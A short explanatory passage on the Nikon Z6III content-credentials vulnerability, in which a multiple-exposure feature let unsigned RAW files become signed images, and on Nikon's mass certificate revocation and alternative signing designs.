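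The flaw was in multiple exposure, a feature that combines several pictures into one and lets the photographer choose an existing RAW file as the first exposure. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, the camera didn't check whether that file was authentic. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that someone could take a RAW file from a Z6III without Content Credentials, combine it with a new exposure, and get a signed picture that passed the authenticity checks. Nikon had labelled the feature a beta version.

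Nikon suspended the service on 5 September and later invalidated every certificate it had issued. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company told users that the credentials on their photographs "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

This was a missing check in ordinary software, not a backdoor. It involved no poisoned data, and there is no sign that anyone planted it. Horshack's method did not require breaking the signature or stealing a key, because the camera signed a picture without checking where all of it came from. A camera with a backdoored denoiser would do the same. Signing in the sensor would have prevented this particular trick, because a sensor signs only the light it has just measured, not a file from a memory card.

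The remedy hurt honest photographers, whose pictures lost their proof along with any forged ones. Apple's system can instead revoke a single photograph or all the photographs from one sensor, which would limit the damage if one phone were compromised. A flaw in every phone's software could still require a mass revocation. Revoking a certificate also works only if the program checking a photograph looks up whether the certificate is still valid.
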